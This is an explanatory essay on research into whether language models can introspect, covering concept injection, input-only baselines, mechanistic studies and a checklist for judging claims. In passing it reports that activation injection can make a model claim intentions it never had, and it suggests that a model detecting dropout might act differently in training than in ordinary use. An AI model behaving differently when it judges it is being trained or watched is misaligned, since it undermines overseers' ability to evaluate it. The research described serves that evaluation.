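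Ethan Perez and Robert Long made the most developed case for using self-reports in 2023. They proposed training models to answer many questions about themselves that researchers can check, while limiting any training that rewards particular answers about consciousness. Researchers could then ask the trained model about experience and other states that matter morally. If the method worked, it would give some reason to think the model's answers depended on its internal states. But the checkable questions all concern access. A model might learn to report those states accurately and still fall back on human phrases when asked about feeling, and researchers would have no answer key to detect this.

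In work published in 2025, Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues instead look for features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important, such as a system's way of monitoring its own perceptions. This method relies much more on how the system works than on what it says, so imitation is less of a problem. But it inherits the disagreements between the theories. Putnam would have added that even with a complete description of how Oscar works, we would still have to decide what to call him.

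## Testing whether language models can report their internal states

Researchers can test whether a language model's reports about itself depend on the states they describe, whether or not anyone would call the model conscious. They can read and change any number inside the model while it works, which nobody can do with a person.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same in every conversation. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations, which can depend on the activations of earlier tokens. The model then scores every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. If we compare the model to a finite-state machine, the weights correspond to the transition table and the activations to the current state.

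OLMo 3 32B, an open model that Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, has an internal state of 5,120 numbers in each of its 64 layers, or 327,680 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, that is about 655 kilobytes, so it is impossible to check the model's self-reports against every possible state.

In normal use, the text determines all of the numbers a language model computes internally. Anyone with the weights and the text can recompute them, and someone with only the text can often guess much about them. If a model reads an insulting message and then reports that it is representing anger, the report may be true, but someone could have guessed the same thing from the message alone.

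### Why conversation cannot settle the question

Since a language model can imitate the way people describe their thoughts, asking it further questions only produces more text of the same kind. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore set four criteria for a report to count as introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy.* The report is true.
- *Grounding.* The report depends causally on the state, and would be different if the state were different. A model that calls itself a transformer, the design behind most language models, is right, but it may only be repeating a sentence from its training.
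- *Internality.* The influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that keeps mentioning bread and then reports a preoccupation with bread may simply have read its earlier words.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose a researcher raises the score of the word "love" just as a model is completing the sentence "I am thinking about". The sentence comes out true, but nothing in the model had registered a thought about love.

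The internality criterion makes Lindsey's definition of introspection stricter than Kammerer and Frankish's, which allows inference. Lindsey does not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly, but gives indirect evidence for it by asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. Activity that represents bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely.

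### What an outsider can work out from the text

Early tests compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. According to Lindsey, Siyuan Song and colleagues replied that models predict any similar model well, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no greater than this similarity would explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that when Song and colleagues tested models on grammar in 2025, some smaller models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language.

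Dillon Plunkett and colleagues got a stronger result in 2025. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose flats, refrigerators and other things for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen weights for five attributes. The training examples showed only the choices. When asked in a fresh conversation how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The correlations for models without this training were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense was not enough to guess the answers. But the preferences were in the weights, and the models may have recalled a fact about themselves learned in training. The experiment doesn't show that they can observe a decision while making it.

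An *input-only baseline* makes the comparison with an outsider more rigorous. Researchers train a simple classifier on the text alone and check whether it predicts the model's state as accurately as the model reports it. If it does, the reports are not evidence of privileged access.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied this baseline to a test by Li Ji-An and colleagues. Li Ji-An's team recorded a model's activations for sentences about everyday conduct, reduced each recording to one number, and split the sentences into two groups by that number. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which suggested that it could read its own activations.

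Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the numbers that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model. In another check, they used labels that still came from the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

They found the same problem in a test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The test measured how strongly a model held to a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt claimed that the capital was Rome. The model had to say which of three groups this strength fell into. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons. In one comparison, the classifier was right 57% of the time,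 while Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. The classifiers probably had more examples to learn from than the 30 in the model's prompt, but their results still show that the text alone can help predict the answer.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's experiments avoid this problem by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. The method, *concept injection*, works as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer, just before the answer begins.
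2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the recording for bread. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for what is particular to bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials.
4. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.
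5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
6. Repeat the conversation with nothing added.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. If the recording for bread was (3, 1, 4) and the average for other words was (1, 1, 2), the vector would be the difference, (2, 0, 2). At strength 2, the researcher would add (4, 0, 4) to the layer. The text is the same with and without the injection, so a classifier that sees only the text could do no better than chance at detecting it.

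Lindsey tried 50 words on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Another Claude model judged the answers, counting an answer as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. The requirement that the report come first is meant to ensure internality, since a model that has already written "bread" can infer from its own text that the thought was injected.

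Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The models usually did not report weak injections, and strong ones made their answers incoherent. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting an injected thought and added that the ocean was calm.

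By the 3/*N* rule, no false alarms in 100 trials puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3%. If the detection rate is 20% and half of the trials have an injection, at least 87% of the "yes" answers are right. But if someone used the model to detect real tampering that affected 1 conversation in 1,000, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right at a false-alarm rate of 3%. A "no" is weak evidence even in the laboratory, because the model misses most injections, and about 44% of the "no" answers come from trials with an injection.

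In another experiment, Lindsey asked models about their intentions. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that reply, the model more often claimed the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different word's vector, or injecting the bread vector after the reply, didn't have the same effect. So the answer depends on earlier activations, as grounding requires. But the experiment also shows that someone who can change the activations can make a model claim an intention it never had.

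### Whether an injection simply produces a "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this in Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions whose answer is "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers.

At least one smaller model fails the same check. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected vectors into Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" when the researchers asked the model about an injected thought, and by about the same amount when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across the 40 combinations, the two effects had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference close to zero. Anyone who had asked only about injected thoughts could have mistaken the shift toward "yes" for introspection.

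Other results are mixed. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it. The model could therefore use only what remained in the stored activations of earlier tokens. With the question alone, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how a model might have access to its earlier activations, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

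The injection hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, which rules out a general push towards "yes". But it shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the shift in answers about the injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model becoming less certain.

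The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. A prompt that falsely described the experiment as retraining the model's weights worked about as well as an accurate description. One of the best prompts combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with a long passage of placeholder text. The explanatory document that helped Qwen reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model's detection rate therefore means little unless the prompt is also reported.

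Lederman and Mahowald asked a larger model, Qwen3-235B, stranger questions. At a layer and strength where it did well on the standard question, it answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the standard question at that layer, so the bias doesn't fully explain the model's answers to the standard question. At many other layers, though, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself.

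### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald's main question was whether models know what someone has injected. They tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B:

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54% | 1% to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32% | 1% to 13% | 0 of 50 |

The ranges cover different injection layers and leave out incoherent answers. With so few control trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

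"Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses (75%) and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should often have been close to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. When the models name the right concept, it is because the injection makes them more likely to output that word.

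Further tests on Qwen support this. When the injection stopped at the end of the question, the detection rate barely changed, but at middle and later layers the right concept came up much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones appeared 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. We would expect this delay if the injection takes time to move the model away from its default guess.

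Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that points the other way. They removed the injection and asked their model to pick the concept from a list of nine. With the explanatory document, scores read from a late layer carried 1.05 bits of information about the right answer, roughly enough to halve the list. Results varied widely by concept, and under the most informative prompt the scores identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist without the model recognising them as injected. Their reply seems fair, because a leftover trace of "programming" could directly raise that item's score, and Lindsey's fourth criterion excludes such cases.

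Singh and colleagues question whether models in Lindsey's experiment detect that someone has altered their activations or only that something is unusual, since both are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which both reproduced Lindsey's result, often classed these trials as injections too.

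That alone is not a serious error, since such a prompt does, in a sense, put a thought into the model. A version with three possible answers (no intervention, altered text or altered activations) is more informative. Llama scored close to chance and chose "altered activations" too often, while Qwen leaned heavily towards "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity would explain the results, but not that the models cannot introspect. A system could observe its own state correctly without knowing what had caused it, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish the two kinds of intervention.

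In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject the choice between introspection and anomaly detection. They count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective access if the report depends on the anomaly, arises internally and does more than translate the anomaly into words. The disagreement is partly about how strictly to define "introspection". Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become too large. Such a rule could be accurate and would respond to the state itself, but it is no more sophisticated than the parity alarm on Moore's machine. Singh and colleagues say researchers need evidence of how a model produces its reports to show that it does more than follow such a rule.

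### How a model produces the report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the process in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The team, which included Lindsey, used Gemma 3 27B and broke its activity down into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. Two groups of features turned out to matter:

- *Evidence carriers* become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones. An injection of "granite", for example, activates a feature for geological terms.
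- *Gates* push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

The model answers "no" by default, and an injection can switch that default off. Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the gates directly. Resetting them to their normal values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers made the model name a concept anyway, its success rate fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, which is consistent with detection and identification being largely separate. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one produced false reports of an injection in up to 25% of trials.

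They also argue that an injection does more than push the model towards answering "yes". If it did only that, reversing the vector should push the model towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two vectors. For 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection whether they added or subtracted the difference.

The ability to tell injected trials from normal ones seems to come from a late stage of training. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether there was one or not. In OLMo, whose training stages are all public, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it on good answers alone.

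Training also appears to suppress these reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at one strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the model improved detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found a strong "yes" signal in Qwen's late layers that faded just before the output. A model's "no" can therefore result partly from how it was trained to answer.

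Zou and colleagues looked for the mechanism with a stricter task. They marked ten tokens in a prompt, injected a vector at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the position. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier output to read and the test needed no judge. The figures below are averages over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%.

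| Model | Right position after an injection | Named a position with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Results varied a lot around these averages. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, for example, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials without an injection. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would be lower for concepts in general.

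They traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens. In each model, sets of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When they made those later heads attend to a different marked position, the model most often named that position instead. This division between detecting and locating resembles Macar and colleagues' result, although the two teams used different methods and tasks.

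### Reporting where the change is

Asking the model to locate an injection avoids the bias towards "yes", because an injection that makes "yes" more likely doesn't help the model choose between sentence 3 and sentence 7. It also lets researchers use changes that have no meaning.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one of two sentences in two ways. *Dropout* sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, and developers sometimes use it in training. *Gaussian noise* adds a small random amount to each activation. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models tested identified the disturbed sentence at least 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. At the strengths used for the later tests, the models still answered at least 95% of simple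 questions about the sentences correctly, so they were not just picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

When models judged a single sentence, none reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of the trials without one. At the highest strengths, most models reported noise at least 95.9% of the time and dropout at least 66%. OLMo was an exception. It located disturbances well but rarely answered "yes" when asked whether there was one. It could locate them better than chance even before its later training, so the abilities to locate and to report a disturbance seem to develop at different stages.

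Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B answered "dropout" almost every time. At the highest strengths, it was right on 99% of the dropout trials but only 14.5% of the noise trials, an average of 57% when guessing would give 50%. It did better when the labels were "masking" and "jitter", recognising noise in up to 87% of trials. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. It is still not known how a model connects the word "noise" with a change in its own activations. A model that recognises dropout might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each, which could be a practical problem.

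Locating a change may be easier than it sounds. Rubin and colleagues injected a vector into one of nine sentences and compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Early in training, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. After the main stage of training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. In untrained networks with random weights, a probe still reached 31.5%, compared with 11.5% without an injection.

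A network of this design therefore passes a trace of the injection on to later tokens without having learned to. Training then teaches the model to use that trace, or something correlated with it, in its answer. The injections in the main test were also very strong, with a vector four times as long as a typical set of activations. When the researchers injected it at a later layer, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, although the probe still scored 83.1%. Success at such a task doesn't show that a model could report something subtler, such as why it preferred one answer to another.

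Researchers can also train the skill directly. Hahami and colleagues trained small Llama models on examples of ten sentences with an injection in one of them, labeled with the right answer. The accuracy of the model with 1 billion weights rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Larger models improved less, and the one with 8 billion weights went from 16.8% to 28.3%. These figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths. At the best settings, the trained models were always right.

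Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to choosing which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task it had not included. The smallest model's score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If the scores are simple percentages of right answers, the untrained model picked the weaker injection about 70% of the time, and training may have done little more than remove that tendency.

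### How to judge a new claim

Suppose a company announces that its model can report when it is guessing, with 84% accuracy over 1,000 questions. Five further questions help us judge how well this result supports the claim.

1. **Which state is the report about?** "Guessing" could mean that the answer is wrong, or that several answers had nearly equal scores inside the model. Only the second is a state of the model. It also matters whether the claim concerns the activations at that moment or a lasting tendency in the weights, as in Plunkett's experiment.

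2. **What is the ground truth?** Suppose the company checked the reports against whether the answers were right. That is only a stand-in, because a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. The recorded scores would be a better standard. A change that the researchers made themselves would be better still, because they would know exactly what it was and when it happened.

3. **How well would an outsider do?** Say the model got 200 questions wrong and flagged 150 of those answers as guesses, along with 110 of the 800 right ones. A second model that saw only the questions might flag 140 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones. Nearly all of the first model's success could then come from recognising hard questions, which doesn't require access to its own state.

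4. **What is the false-alarm rate?** Here it is 110 out of 800, or about 14%. A model that never reported guessing would have scored 80%, so the advertised 84% is less impressive than it sounds. If only 2% of answers were wrong in everyday use and the other rates stayed the same, about 10% of the flags would be right. The number of control trials matters too, as does the number of answers that the researchers threw out as incoherent.

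5. **Which rival explanation fits the same results?** The model may have learned to express doubt about certain topics, such as medicine. To find out, researchers need a case in which the two explanations predict different answers. They could keep the question fixed and alter the activations so that two answers have nearly equal scores. If the model then reports guessing more often, and the same change doesn't affect its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, the topic can't be the whole explanation.
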